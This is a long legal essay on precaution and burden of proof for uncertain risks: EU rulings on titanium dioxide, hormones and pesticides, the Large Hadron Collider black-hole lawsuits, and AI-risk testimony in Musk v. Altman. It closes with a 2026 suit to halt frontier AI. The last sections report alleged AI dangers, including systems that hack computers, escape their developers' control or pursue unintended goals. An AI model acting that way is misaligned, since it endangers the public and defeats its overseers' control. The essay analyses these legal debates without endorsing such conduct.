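The EU's treatment of the white pigment titanium dioxide shows how much the burden of proof matters. In 2021 the EU's food safety agency said it could not rule out that titanium dioxide particles in food damage DNA. Food additives need approval, so that doubt was enough for the EU to ban the pigment in food in 2022. To classify a chemical as a hazard, however, officials have to produce reliable evidence against it. Also in 2022, a court annulled the EU's decision to classify titanium dioxide powder as a suspected carcinogen when inhaled.

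Approval systems have their own weakness, because the company with the most to gain supplies most of the evidence. *Fact or Fiction* examines a 2019 case in which French activists, on trial for damaging containers of weedkiller, argued that the EU's approval system for pesticides was not precautionary enough. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, upheld the system. It said companies must prove their products safe, but authorities must also consider other relevant evidence and must not give the company's studies the most weight in every case.

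Part of the burden moves to the regulator once a product has been approved. In 2000 the Commission ordered the withdrawal of several slimming drugs that it had allowed to stay on sale in 1996. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court of First Instance in Joined Cases T-74/00* reports that the Court of First Instance annulled the withdrawals because the medical data were "strictly identical" to those of 1996 and officials had not changed their view of the acceptable risk. The court said a regulator can withdraw a drug without resolving the scientific uncertainty, but needs solid and convincing evidence that reasonably raises doubts about whether the drug is safe or effective. The Court of Justice later upheld the result on a separate ground, that the Commission had lacked the power to order the withdrawals.

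The same doubt can therefore have different effects before and after a drug is approved. Suppose one good study suggests that a drug damages the liver and another, equally good, finds no damage. If the drug is new, the regulator can refuse to approve it until the company resolves the conflict. If the drug is already on sale and the regulator knew about both studies when approving it, the company can probably keep selling it.

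### Hormones in beef

European precautionary measures must also comply with international trade law. In the 1980s the European Community, the EU's predecessor, banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, and the United States and Canada later complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). According to a trade law course from the Jean Monnet Program (2025), the WTO's food safety agreement lets countries set standards stricter than international ones if they have a scientific justification or have appropriately assessed the risks.

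The WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, said in a January 1998 ruling that governments usually follow mainstream science but may also act in good faith on a divergent opinion from "qualified and respected sources". A minority of experts can therefore be enough. But governments cannot rely on the theoretical uncertainty that always remains because science can never prove a substance absolutely safe. The *Pfizer* judges later similarly rejected purely hypothetical risks as grounds for action and zero risk as a goal.

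The Europeans still lost, because they had studies suggesting that the hormones can cause cancer in general but had not assessed the risk from residues in meat. The closest thing to such an assessment came from George Lucier, an American scientist who advised the WTO panel. He estimated that about 110,000 of every million women would develop breast cancer, and that one of those cancers would come from eating hormone-treated beef. The European Union then had about 190 million women, so his estimate implied about 190 cancers from the beef over their lifetimes. The Appellate Body rejected the estimate mainly because Lucier had not based it on his own studies of residues in meat. It did not say that the risk was too small to matter.

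The EU kept its ban, and in 1999 the United States imposed retaliatory tariffs on about $117 million of European goods a year. The EU then commissioned further scientific reviews. In 2003 it made its ban on the hormone oestradiol permanent and its bans on five other hormones provisional. It then argued that the sanctions should end. A WTO panel disagreed, but in 2008 the Appellate Body reversed the panel's main findings on the science.

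The Appellate Body held that the panel should have asked whether respectable evidence and coherent reasoning supported the EU's assessment, even if most scientists disagreed, instead of trying to decide which scientists were right. The panel had also consulted two experts who had helped write the international assessments the EU disputed. As with the breast implant panel, the experts' links to one side of the dispute undermined their advice.

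The EU won these points, but the Appellate Body had too few undisputed findings to decide whether the new ban was lawful. It told the parties to start new proceedings and left the sanctions in place. In 2009 the EU and the United States agreed to a compromise instead. The EU kept its ban and opened a larger quota for hormone-free beef, while the United States gradually reduced its tariffs.

The hormones dispute also affected EU law. One of the hormones, progesterone, is used in veterinary medicines, and an EU committee had found it safe for that purpose. The Commission hesitated to act on this advice, and a lower court held it liable for the delay. The Court of Justice of the European Union reversed that ruling in *Commission of the European Communities v CEVA Santé Animale SA* (2005), in part because the lower court had not explained why the Commission had to follow this committee when other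 scientists disagreed.

### Bees, titanium dioxide and the limits of deference

In 2013 the Commission restricted three neonicotinoids, insecticides that farmers often apply to seeds. The EU's food safety agency had found that some uses could poison bees and that there were large gaps in the data. Bayer argued that the Commission had acted too early and on too little evidence. The lower court rejected its challenge in 2018, as did the Court of Justice in May 2021. Because the pesticides had already been approved, the Commission had to show that new knowledge undermined the earlier finding of safety. But it did not need an exhaustive assessment first, because regulators use the precautionary principle when they cannot make one.

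The Commission also restricted fipronil, another insecticide, in 2013 to protect bees. On the day it ruled against Bayer, the lower court annulled most of those restrictions because the Commission had not assessed their likely effects. Under the Commission's own guidelines, officials taking precautionary measures should examine the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting. The Commission had not examined them at all, though the court did not require any particular balance between them.

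The titanium dioxide case was about a scientific error. In 2016, France proposed classifying the powder as a presumed human carcinogen. The European Chemicals Agency's risk committee preferred the weaker category of suspected carcinogen, and the Commission followed its advice in 2019. The committee had relied heavily on a study in which rats inhaled the powder and developed lung tumours.

Any fine dust can overload a rat's lungs if the dose is high enough, and tumours that appear under those conditions may reveal little about the substance itself. The committee concluded that the overload in the study was acceptable, based on a calculation that used the density of single particles. But the particles clump together with air between them, and the law firm Bergeson & Campbell notes that single particles are always denser than the clumps. For example, 10 milligrams of dust in a rat's lungs would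 occupy 2.5 cubic millimetres at a density of 4 grams per cubic centimetre, but 5 cubic millimetres at half that density. If the lungs stop clearing dust properly at 3 cubic millimetres, the experiment would seem usable at the higher density, but the rat would be overloaded at the lower one.

The lower court annulled the classification in November 2022, and France and the Commission appealed. ALTIUS's *Titanium dioxide* (2025) explains that the Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice, sided with them. The judges upheld the annulment. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification of titanium* (2025), they found that the committee had not considered every relevant factor in assessing the rat study. They also held that the lower court had gone too far by deciding for itself whether the committee's density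 value was appropriate, since that required a scientific assessment.

Judges may therefore tell experts they have overlooked something important, but may not supply the right answer. ALTIUS calls this distinction subtle, because a judge often has to work out roughly the right answer to recognize a mistake. The distinction is still useful because the committee could consider the clumping, explain why it doesn't matter and reach the same conclusion, just as the FCC could have kept its radiation limits by answering the studies it had ignored.

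Bailleux sees the 2025 judgment as a sign that the Court of Justice is reluctant to review scientific assessments properly. He also points out that it left open the difficult question of whether tumours from overloaded lungs show an "intrinsic property" of causing cancer. EU law allows a substance to be classified as a carcinogen only if it has such a property. The lower court had held that these tumours do not show one, and the Court of Justice did not need to decide whether that was right. If it is, officials could not use the classification to warn about many dusts that are dangerous only in large amounts.

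### Whether precaution forbids everything

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, made the best-known criticism of the precautionary principle in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) and later in a book, *Laws of Fear*. He argued that a strong version of the principle is incoherent because it forbids every course, including doing nothing. If we must avoid anything that might cause serious harm, we must usually avoid regulation too, because it also creates risks. A regulator who delays a new medicine to study its side effects may cause deaths among patients who needed it, and a country that closes its nuclear power stations may burn more coal.

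Sunstein thought people fail to notice this because they pay attention to only some of the risks. They worry more about dangers that are easy to picture, and they mind losing what they have more than missing a possible gain. In the virginiamycin case, the Council concentrated on future hospital patients. Banning the drug also risked more disease among piglets and more use of antibiotics to treat them, both of which happened in Denmark.

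This argument works against a rule that forbids an activity for any possible harm, but European courts do not apply such a rule. Under *Pfizer*, officials need scientific evidence of the risk and may not aim to eliminate it. Their measures must also be proportionate, and in the fipronil ruling judges enforced the requirement to consider the effects of acting. The 1992 Rio Declaration, an international statement on the environment, is also limited. It says that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Sunstein accepts weak versions of the principle like this one, and he supports special precautions against potential catastrophes when nobody can assign probabilities to them.

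The narrower versions of the principle avoid the contradiction, but they give regulators much less guidance. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a pesticide will cause 1,000 deaths, and that banning it would certainly cause 200 deaths by reducing harvests. The expected number of deaths is 100 with the pesticide and 200 without it. A regulator who considers only the pesticide's risk will ban it, while one who considers both risks will not. The precautionary principle rules out waiting for proof that the pesticide is dangerous, but it gives the second regulator no way to choose between two risks that are both supported by evidence.

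Regulators usually know much more about the product they are reviewing than about what people will use instead. After the EU restricted neonicotinoids, some oilseed rape growers sprayed more pyrethroids, an older group of insecticides that can also harm bees.

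## The Large Hadron Collider and lawsuits to prevent the end of the world

Between 2008 and 2010, judges in several countries considered lawsuits to restrain the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator near Geneva. The plaintiffs feared it would make a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Resistant bacteria, cancer and dying bees were familiar problems before European regulators acted on antibiotics, hormones and pesticides, but the harm feared from the LHC had never happened, and nobody would survive it to sue afterwards.

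CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics, built the LHC in a circular tunnel 27 kilometres in circumference. Magnets steer two beams of protons, which travel in opposite directions at almost the speed of light, and physicists study the particles produced when the protons collide. CERN designed the machine for collisions at 14 teraelectronvolts (TeV), seven times the energy of the next most powerful collider.

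A black hole is a region where gravity is so strong that not even light can escape. One made from colliding protons would be far smaller than an atom, and its gravity would be too weak to pull in its surroundings. Because atoms are mostly empty space, it would pass through solid rock and grow only when it hit a particle. The critics feared that it might hit particles often enough to consume the planet.

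### Three safety arguments in nine years

*The Black Hole Case*, by the American law professor Eric Johnson (2009), describes how physicists changed their main argument for safety twice between 1999 and 2008. In 1999 a team reviewing a smaller collider on Long Island calculated, assuming that space has three dimensions, that no accelerator in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 other theorists showed that the LHC might make black holes as often as once a second if space has extra, hidden dimensions. *Law and the end of the world* (Cartlidge, 2010) explains that gravity may seem weak only because it leaks into these tiny dimensions, so it could be much stronger at the very short distances the LHC can probe.

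A group appointed by CERN accepted in 2003 that the LHC might make black holes, but argued that they would evaporate at once. Stephen Hawking had calculated in 1974 that black holes give off radiation and lose mass, and that the smallest lose it fastest. Most physicists believed him, though nobody had observed the effect. In 2004 William Unruh, whose work had helped establish the theory, wrote with a colleague that whether real black holes radiate "remains an open question". Unruh later said that the LHC's critics had missed his point, and that physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate.

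CERN looked for an argument that would hold even if Hawking was wrong that black holes evaporate. Steven Giddings, who had co-written one of the 2001 papers, and the CERN theorist Michelangelo Mangano calculated how fast a stable black hole would grow inside the Earth. With three extra dimensions, it would take at least six billion years to consume the planet, by which time the Sun will probably have engulfed it. With only one extra dimension, it might take as little as 300,000 years, which they did not consider long enough to be reassuring.

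They therefore turned to cosmic rays, particles from space that have struck the Earth throughout its history, some with more energy than the LHC can produce. If such collisions made dangerous black holes, the Earth should have disappeared long ago. But a cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost at rest, so any black hole it made would keep moving and could pass through the planet. In the LHC, protons meet head-on and their momentum largely cancels out, so a black hole might remain in the Earth.

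To close this gap, Giddings and Mangano needed objects dense enough to stop a fast black hole. They considered neutron stars, but their magnetic fields can slow incoming cosmic rays too much. They settled on eight white dwarfs (the dense remains of ordinary stars) with a suitable mass, age and magnetic field. Cosmic rays have bombarded these stars for a very long time without destroying them.

Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". CERN's safety group, relying on their paper, wrote of "no conceivable danger". A CERN committee then said the work excluded "any possibility" of danger, although the physics was the same in all three documents.

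Johnson distrusts CERN's safety case because its reasons changed while its conclusion never did. John Ellis, a CERN theorist in the safety group, gave him some support by telling Cartlidge that the reviews had no scientific motivation and were "a foregone conclusion". But counting discarded arguments makes the case for safety look weaker than it was. CERN did not need to abandon the argument that black holes would evaporate when it added the one about white dwarfs, and most physicists still believed in evaporation. By 2008 a disaster required extra dimensions of the right kind, an error in Hawking's theory, fast black hole growth and a mistake about the stars.

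### Rainer Plaga's dissent

Rainer Plaga, an astrophysicist employed by the German government but writing in a private capacity, posted a critique of the Giddings and Mangano paper in August 2008. He accepted much of it but argued that a small risk of catastrophe remained. One objection relied on a 2002 model by Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms in which some tiny black holes survive much longer than Hawking's theory predicts. Plaga calculated that such a black hole might grow quickly on Earth and release as much energy every second as 12 megatons of TNT, yet leave a white dwarf intact. In that case, the survival of white dwarfs would not show that the collider was safe.

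Plaga also objected that Giddings and Mangano had considered only black holes above a minimum size. Nobody can reliably predict how smaller ones behave, and they might pass through a white dwarf. He proposed that CERN raise the LHC's energy in small steps rather than close it.

Giddings and Mangano replied within 19 days. They said Plaga had applied a formula inconsistently and that his scenario was implausible, but they did not answer his point about size. Plaga denied the inconsistency in a revised version, and the exchange ended there.

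Casadio and Harms, whose model Plaga had borrowed, then published an analysis with a colleague arguing that the LHC could not cause catastrophic black hole growth. That counts heavily against Plaga's first objection. In his second, he identified a gap in the proof of safety, but he did not show that a black hole small enough to escape a white dwarf would be dangerous.

An electrical fault damaged the LHC in September 2008, before its first collisions, and CERN ended up raising the energy gradually anyway. The machine ran at up to 8 TeV at first and reached 13 TeV in 2015. The years since are evidence against Plaga's explosion and against the chaos theorist Otto Rössler's calculation that the Earth might last only about five years after the first full-energy collisions. They provide almost no evidence about a black hole that would need 300,000 years to grow, so Ellis was wrong to tell colleagues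 in 2008 that a few weeks of operation would prove the safety group right.

### *Sancho v. Department of Energy*

Several people tried to stop the LHC in court. CERN's treaties with Switzerland and France protect it from lawsuits there, so a Swiss case failed. The European Court of Human Rights sent a short email refusing to order interim measures, without giving reasons.

In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued CERN and the US government in Hawaii. They relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires an environmental impact statement before any "major Federal action" that significantly affects the environment. They also cited the European precautionary principle, which Judge Helen Gillmor held was not part of American law.

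Gillmor dismissed the case, *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al*, in the US District Court for the District of Hawaii in September 2008. The United States had contributed $531 million, less than a tenth of the construction cost, and had only a non-voting observer on CERN's council. She ruled that this was too little money and control to make the project a major federal action, so she had no jurisdiction. She acknowledged the "disagreement among scientists" and said the debate concerned more people than physicists, but thought it belonged in politics. If the plaintiffs had won, they would have gotten only a pause while officials wrote the impact statement.

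Wagner appealed, and in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), three Ninth Circuit judges upheld the dismissal because he lacked standing. A future injury can give standing only if there is a "credible threat of harm". The judges said Wagner had alleged at most that the experiments had "potential adverse consequences". They said a "speculative fear of future harm" is not an injury.

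The court also found that the US government could not have caused the feared harm, because it did not control CERN. A ruling could not have prevented the harm either, because Wagner had never properly served CERN with the lawsuit and CERN was not a party. He would have lost on these grounds even if he had proved that the LHC would destroy the Earth. The decision is therefore a poor guide to future cases about feared disasters, and the court designated it non-precedential. Plaintiffs who sue American companies over systems those companies control, as in the current suit to halt frontier AI, do not face these two obstacles.

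The judges' remark that Wagner's fear was speculative is still troubling, because they discussed no physics and the "credible threat" test should exclude only weakly supported fears.

### The German sliding scale

Germany's constitutional court gave much fuller reasons when, on 18 February 2010, it refused to take up a complaint about the LHC (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2010). The complainant, a German citizen living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN, wanted her government to use its influence as a CERN member to limit the LHC to energies that older accelerators had already reached. She argued that the limit should stay until experiment or observation had refuted the warnings. Lower courts had turned her down.

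The court did not treat the fact that the harm was still in the future as a reason to reject her complaint. It also did not require her to finish the main case first, even though she had lost only in urgent proceedings. A final judgment would have come after the LHC reached the energy she feared, and if she was right, she would by then have lost her rights for good.

The German constitution protects life and physical integrity, and it obliges the state to guard people against threats from others. The judges held that the greater the possible harm, the lower the probability that triggers this duty. If many people could suffer serious harm, early signs of a developing danger are enough. An event of "apocalyptic" scale must be "practically excluded" according to the state of science and technology. If there is an intelligible way for a catastrophe to happen, and scientists are discussing it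 or at least cannot completely exclude it, the state must take precautions, and it must stop the activity if it is taking part.

The sliding scale resembles the error-cost formula and Judge Wright's reasoning in *Ethyl*, the leaded petrol case, but the German judges set no numerical threshold. For the worst harms they asked whether science rules the event out, so they did not have to estimate a probability that nobody can measure.

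They took this standard from the court's 1978 decision about a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. A lower court had doubted whether the law allowing such reactors was constitutional. The constitutional court upheld it, reasoning that a demand for absolute safety would rule out almost any technology, because human knowledge is never complete. The state may license a reactor only if the best available science practically excludes the harm. What remains beyond that point is residual risk, which everyone in society has to bear. (Engineers finished the Kalkar reactor in the 1980s, but it never went into operation.)

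The 2010 order applies the same idea to research. Experiments that go beyond current knowledge can always have unexpected results, so a state that tolerated no residual risk could hardly permit large-scale basic science. Officials must still consult every available source of knowledge and have experts assess the risk.

### Why the German complaint failed

The Bundesverfassungsgericht required a coherent account of the danger before the sliding scale applies, so predicting the end of the world is not enough to trigger this strict standard. Officials must consider every tenable scientific view, but they need not refute every warning. The judges noted that even the minority of scientists who thought a disaster possible claimed only that nobody had disproved their theoretical models. Most physicists who had studied the question thought the assumptions behind those models were impossible.

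A person who raises a warning must address attempts to refute it, argue at a professional level, and support it with claims that don't contradict well-established knowledge in the field. The complainant had attacked Hawking's theory, although the argument for safety no longer depended on it. She also relied on ideas such as an "atto-quasar", which by her own account nobody had published or worked out even in outline.

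The judges also rejected causal stories that were invented for a single experiment and that nobody can test independently. If such stories were enough, opponents could stop any research project by writing a warning to fit it.

These requirements apply no matter how large the alleged harm is. The judges explained why by contrasting the LHC case with the reactor cases, in which nobody doubted that a reactor contains lethal radioactivity and the question was whether engineers could control it. In the LHC case, the parties disputed whether there was any danger at all.

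This order of questions is the most useful part of the ruling because it prevents a plaintiff who lacks a coherent explanation from winning by predicting a worse disaster. But the ruling gives great power to whoever decides which explanations are coherent. The judges left that decision mainly to the government, which relied on the prevailing scientific view, and reviewed only whether the government had considered the evidence responsibly.

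Plaga's critique would have been a harder test than the complainant's theories because he had answered the main safety paper directly and used a published model. The government could probably still have won by pointing to the replies from Giddings and Mangano and from the physicists who developed the model. The judges left open whether the duty to protect applies when an international organisation such as CERN creates the danger.

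### When every expert has a stake

Relying on the prevailing view is harder to defend when the scientists who hold it want the experiment to go ahead. CERN says half the world's particle physicists come there for research. Johnson says all five members of the 2008 safety group worked in CERN's theory division, though Cartlidge says one was an outsider. The selectors for the breast implant panel could exclude anyone who had studied implants, but a court that excluded everyone with ties to CERN might have few particle physicists to choose from.

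Johnson thinks American law has no good way to handle such a case. Under *Daubert* a judge asks whether an expert's theory is testable, but confirming the critics' theory would mean destroying the Earth. A judge may also ask whether other scientists accept the theory, but the plaintiffs claim that those scientists have misjudged their own experiment.

Cost-benefit analysis is no more help, because the result changes with the assumptions. Judge Richard Posner estimated that the Long Island collider would produce a net loss of $100 million, assuming a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction over ten years. He valued each life at $50,000, a low figure he thought suited tiny risks, and guessed that the research was worth $250 million a year. Johnson changed these two figures to $35,000 and $350 million, which he thought just as defensible, and got a net gain of $1.1 billion.

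He therefore proposes that judges examine how the scientists reached their conclusion. A judge would ask whether the underlying theory is new or changing quickly, and how likely ordinary mistakes are in the data, calculations or assumptions. She would also look for group pressure, self-deception and self-interest, using internal documents and sworn testimony. A judge with serious doubts on any of these points could order a halt.

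Such mistakes have happened. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent found errors in both of the main safety papers on the Long Island collider. In one, the team had calculated that under certain assumptions the chance of catastrophe was below 1 in 5,000, and called this "a comfortable margin of error". They revised the paper after Kent objected. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb to yield five megatons. It yielded 15 because they had ignored the contribution of one form of lithium. The LHC's safety case has weak points too, since the data on five of the eight white dwarfs came from a single paper.

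Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, adds that judges should trust simple safety arguments more than complicated ones, because complicated ones leave more room for bias. He also suggests comparing what scientists say about their own experiments with what they say about other people's risks. The physicist Lisa Randall, for example, warned that financial experts had conflicts of interest and had overlooked unlikely disasters, but she was content to rely on physicists about the LHC.

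The physicists who replied to Johnson in Cartlidge's article thought he was avoiding the real question. Ellis said a court's job is to get at the truth, so it cannot avoid asking whether the science is right. Don Lincoln of Fermilab, an American laboratory, argued that adversarial trials give too much weight to claims the science does not support, and that a project's fate could depend on "a silver tongue". CERN's spokesman pointed out that outside scientists and a journal's referees had reviewed CERN's safety work.

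Outside review answers part of the complaint about independence, although reviewers in the same field may also depend on CERN. The bigger weakness in Johnson's proposal is that his tests hardly distinguish dangerous projects from safe ones. Almost any large experiment has a close-knit staff who have spent years on it and want it to succeed. If nine out of ten safe projects failed such a test, along with every dangerous one, failing it would raise the odds that a project is dangerous by only a ninth.

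Johnson relies on a 1946 case to show that American courts can forbid an activity merely because it is dangerous. A railway sued to stop a mine from removing the coal pillars that supported a mountainside above its tracks. The trial judge refused, because a landslide would kill people only if it happened to hit a train. The appeals court reversed him and said it would "not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". But the trial judge had found that the mining would probably make the ground slip, so the danger was known and only its timing was uncertain. The German judges distinguished reactors, whose dangers were known, from the LHC on the same basis.

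Johnson's questions are better suited to deciding how much independent checking a project needs. Kent wanted experts with no stake in an experiment to assess its risks well in advance, against a previously agreed limit on acceptable risk. The physicist Francesco Calogero suggested appointing one team to assess an experiment's danger objectively and another to argue that it is dangerous. Both proposals would work best before anyone has spent billions on the machine, but an American judge might have to rule on a temporary halt ten days after the suit begins.

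### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Three philosophers then at Oxford, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, gave a mathematical reason for this kind of checking, which Johnson adopts. When experts calculate a tiny probability of disaster, the figure is valid only if their argument is sound. The full probability also includes the cases in which it is flawed:

**P(harm) = P(harm | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | argument flawed) × P(flawed)**

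The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose experts put the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 100 chance that their argument contains a serious flaw, and the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 if the argument is flawed. The first part of the sum is about 0.000000001, and the second is 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 0.00001. The total risk is therefore about 1 in 100,000, roughly ten thousand times the experts' estimate, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that their argument is flawed.

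Even if the experts lowered their estimate from one in a billion to one in a trillion trillion, the total risk would still be about 1 in 100,000. Mangano said in a talk that if the LHC could make dangerous black holes, the chance of a particular white dwarf surviving was below 10⁻⁴⁰. That number is persuasive only if the reasoning behind it is right.

A flaw rate of 1 in 100 is not absurd. Johnson cites one study suggesting that as many as 1 in 100 articles in the life sciences may contain errors serious enough for retraction, and another that found faulty statistics in about 1 in 10 articles in two leading journals. One of the LHC's own magnet units broke apart during a test in 2007 because its designers had missed a simple imbalance of forces, which also went unnoticed in four engineering reviews.

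These rates alone cannot justify an injunction, because they do not measure how likely a disaster is if the argument is flawed. The table varies only that likelihood, keeping the experts' estimate at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at 1 in 100.

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of disaster | Expected deaths among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 100,000 | About 80,000 |
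| 1 in a million | About 1 in 91 million | About 88 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 8 |

Nobody has data that a judge could use to determine which row applies to the LHC. Johnson accepts that a mistake in the safety assessment would not mean that the collider is dangerous. If an engineer's proof that a bridge will stand contains an error, the bridge will usually stand anyway. Many of the errors that lead journals to retract papers would also leave a conclusion about safety unchanged.

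The argument also applies to far too many things. The safety case for any new vaccine, power station or computer network might be flawed, and an imaginative opponent can usually describe how the technology could cause a catastrophe. If a judge treats human extinction as an infinite loss, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it outweighs every possible benefit. The argument that stopping the activity is safe might also be flawed. Johnson himself says that general distrust of science "proves too much", because it would discredit the critics' physics along with CERN's.

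Germany's Federal Constitutional Court treated the possibility that established science is mistaken as a residual risk. It described scientific knowledge as always provisional and said the government may rely on what has stood the test so far. The rule is reasonable for a court asked to stop an experiment, but it could make officials complacent about the risk of a flawed argument, which they can reduce by having more people check the argument.

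They can also ask for a second argument that does not depend on the first. If two safety arguments each have a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. CERN's two later arguments are fairly close to independent, because Hawking could be wrong about evaporation without affecting the evidence from white dwarfs. But both rely on the same community of physicists to notice mistakes, so the chance that both are flawed is probably higher than 1 in 10,000.

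## AI catastrophe in court: Musk v. Altman and the suit to halt frontier AI

American judges dismissed the collider cases without hearing any physicists. In March 2026 a federal judge in California had to decide whether a jury could hear an expert say that artificial intelligence might cause a catastrophe. The question arose in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which he and Sam Altman helped found as a nonprofit in 2015. Musk gave it $38 million, left its board in 2018, and sued Altman, OpenAI and others in 2024, alleging that they had abandoned its charitable mission for profit.

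Musk's lawyers hired Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has studied AI for nearly fifty years, to explain why that mission mattered. OpenAI asked the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to exclude him. She ruled on 25 March in the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), which lists Russell's four proposed opinions, including one on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at most intellectual tasks.

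| Russell's opinion | OpenAI's main objection | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a powerful and transformative technology | Irrelevant to the charity dispute | Admitted |
| Without investment and progress in understanding and controlling AI, it presents substantial risks of misuse, malfunction and effects on society | Irrelevant to the charity dispute | Admitted |
| Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue AGI despite the risks | Based only on his say-so and an anonymous news article | Admitted |
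| If nobody adequately addresses the risks, they could become catastrophic | Speculative and unreliable | Excluded |

Gonzalez Rogers found Russell qualified to discuss AI's power, its risks and the incentives behind it. OpenAI objected that he had no opinion on its safety practices, but she answered that his testimony could still help jurors decide whether the company had broken its commitments by pursuing profit. She accepted his long experience and the evidence he cited of massive private investment in AI as support for his opinion on incentives.

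### Other people's probabilities

Russell's report cited estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. At a hearing on 13 March, according to Local News Matters, a Bay Area news site, OpenAI's lawyer said Russell had put the risk at 1 to 3 percent a year over ten years. That would come to 10 to 26 percent over the decade. Musk's lawyers replied that Russell was citing industry leaders' estimates only to support his view that a risk exists, and confirmed that he did not adopt the numbers as his own.

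That concession gave the judge her first ground for excluding the fourth opinion: it relayed hearsay. Hearsay is a statement made outside court and offered as proof that its content is true. Experts may rely on hearsay when forming an opinion, as a doctor relies on a laboratory report, but they have to apply their own expertise to it. Gonzalez Rogers quoted an earlier ruling that an expert cannot be "a conduit or transmitter" for other people's statements. Her second ground was Rule 403, which lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. OpenAI's lawyer had argued that jurors might start worrying about themselves and their families.

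The judge admitted an opinion that the risks of AI are substantial, so she did not treat all testimony about AI risk as unscientific. She objected to the extinction estimates because the witness presenting them had not analysed them, not because she found them too high. The order is less convincing about the rest of the fourth opinion. Both of her grounds concern the probabilities, but she also excluded the more modest claim that neglected risks could become catastrophic.

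Elsewhere in the order, the judge admitted an estimate by Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, that 50 to 75 percent of OpenAI's value came from Musk's contributions. That figure is also hard to verify, but Wazzan had worked it out himself, partly from Musk's share of the early funding, so OpenAI's lawyers could question him about each step. The judge said the issue was not whether she agreed with him. She treated press articles similarly. She excluded testimony that repeated a *Wall Street Journal* article because no witness had written it, but allowed two former OpenAI directors to answer questions about an article of their own.

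Russell could have avoided the hearsay problem by calculating a figure himself, but the result might still have looked unreliable. Suppose an expert estimates a 50 percent chance of AGI within ten years, a 20 percent chance that its makers then lose control of it, and a 10 percent chance that this leads to catastrophe. Their product is 1 percent. If each estimate could be half or double the true value, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.13 percent to 8 percent. An opposing lawyer would ask what evidence supports each estimate, and the last two have no past cases to draw on.

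### What the jury heard

On 30 April, shortly before Russell was due to testify, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo showed a slide mentioning the risk of a catastrophic event. He argued that the order had banned only numbers. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that the judge disagreed and told him Russell could not discuss catastrophe or extinction at all, because the trial was about a charitable trust. When Molo insisted that the risk was real, she answered, "I believe that you believe that," and said that his client was developing the same technology. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reports that she also said a federal court might hold a trial on AI's safety "one day".

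The jurors had already heard about extinction from Musk, who testified that AI "could also kill everyone". The judge could allow this without inconsistency because Musk was explaining why he had founded OpenAI, and his motive mattered whether or not his fear was justified. Oddly, though, jurors heard the most alarming claim from a businessman with a stake in the case rather than from the scientist, whom OpenAI's lawyers could have questioned about the evidence.

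Russell testified on 4 May, at $5,000 an hour. According to SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI's Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*, he told the jury about discrimination, job losses, misinformation, and users whose emotional attachment to chatbots ends in psychosis. He also said that the first company to develop AGI would have a very big advantage, and that the resulting "winner take all" struggle itself threatens humanity. eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* adds that he discussed cybersecurity and misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. The article points out that none of this testimony showed OpenAI had broken a particular promise.

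The case ended on 18 May without an answer to that question either. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (2026) reports that nine advisory jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. They believed he had known of the conduct he complained about for more than three years before suing. Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, and Musk's lawyer said he would appeal. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes that the jurors did not need to decide whether Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had aided a breach of trust.

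### A suit to stop the companies

The trial on AI safety that Gonzalez Rogers imagined may take place in a state court instead. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the injunction they seek would bar further development of products like ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

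They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. Plaintiffs can use it to enforce other laws, sometimes including laws they could not sue under directly. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to build better AI
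- developing AGI or superintelligence, which would far surpass human ability
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The nonprofits also call this conduct a public nuisance, which in California means a substantial and unreasonable interference with the public's health, comfort or use of property. The hacking claim is the easiest to fit into existing law, because breaking into computers is already illegal. No statute plainly forbids attempting to build AGI, so the nonprofits have to persuade a judge that the attempt is itself a nuisance or an unfair practice.

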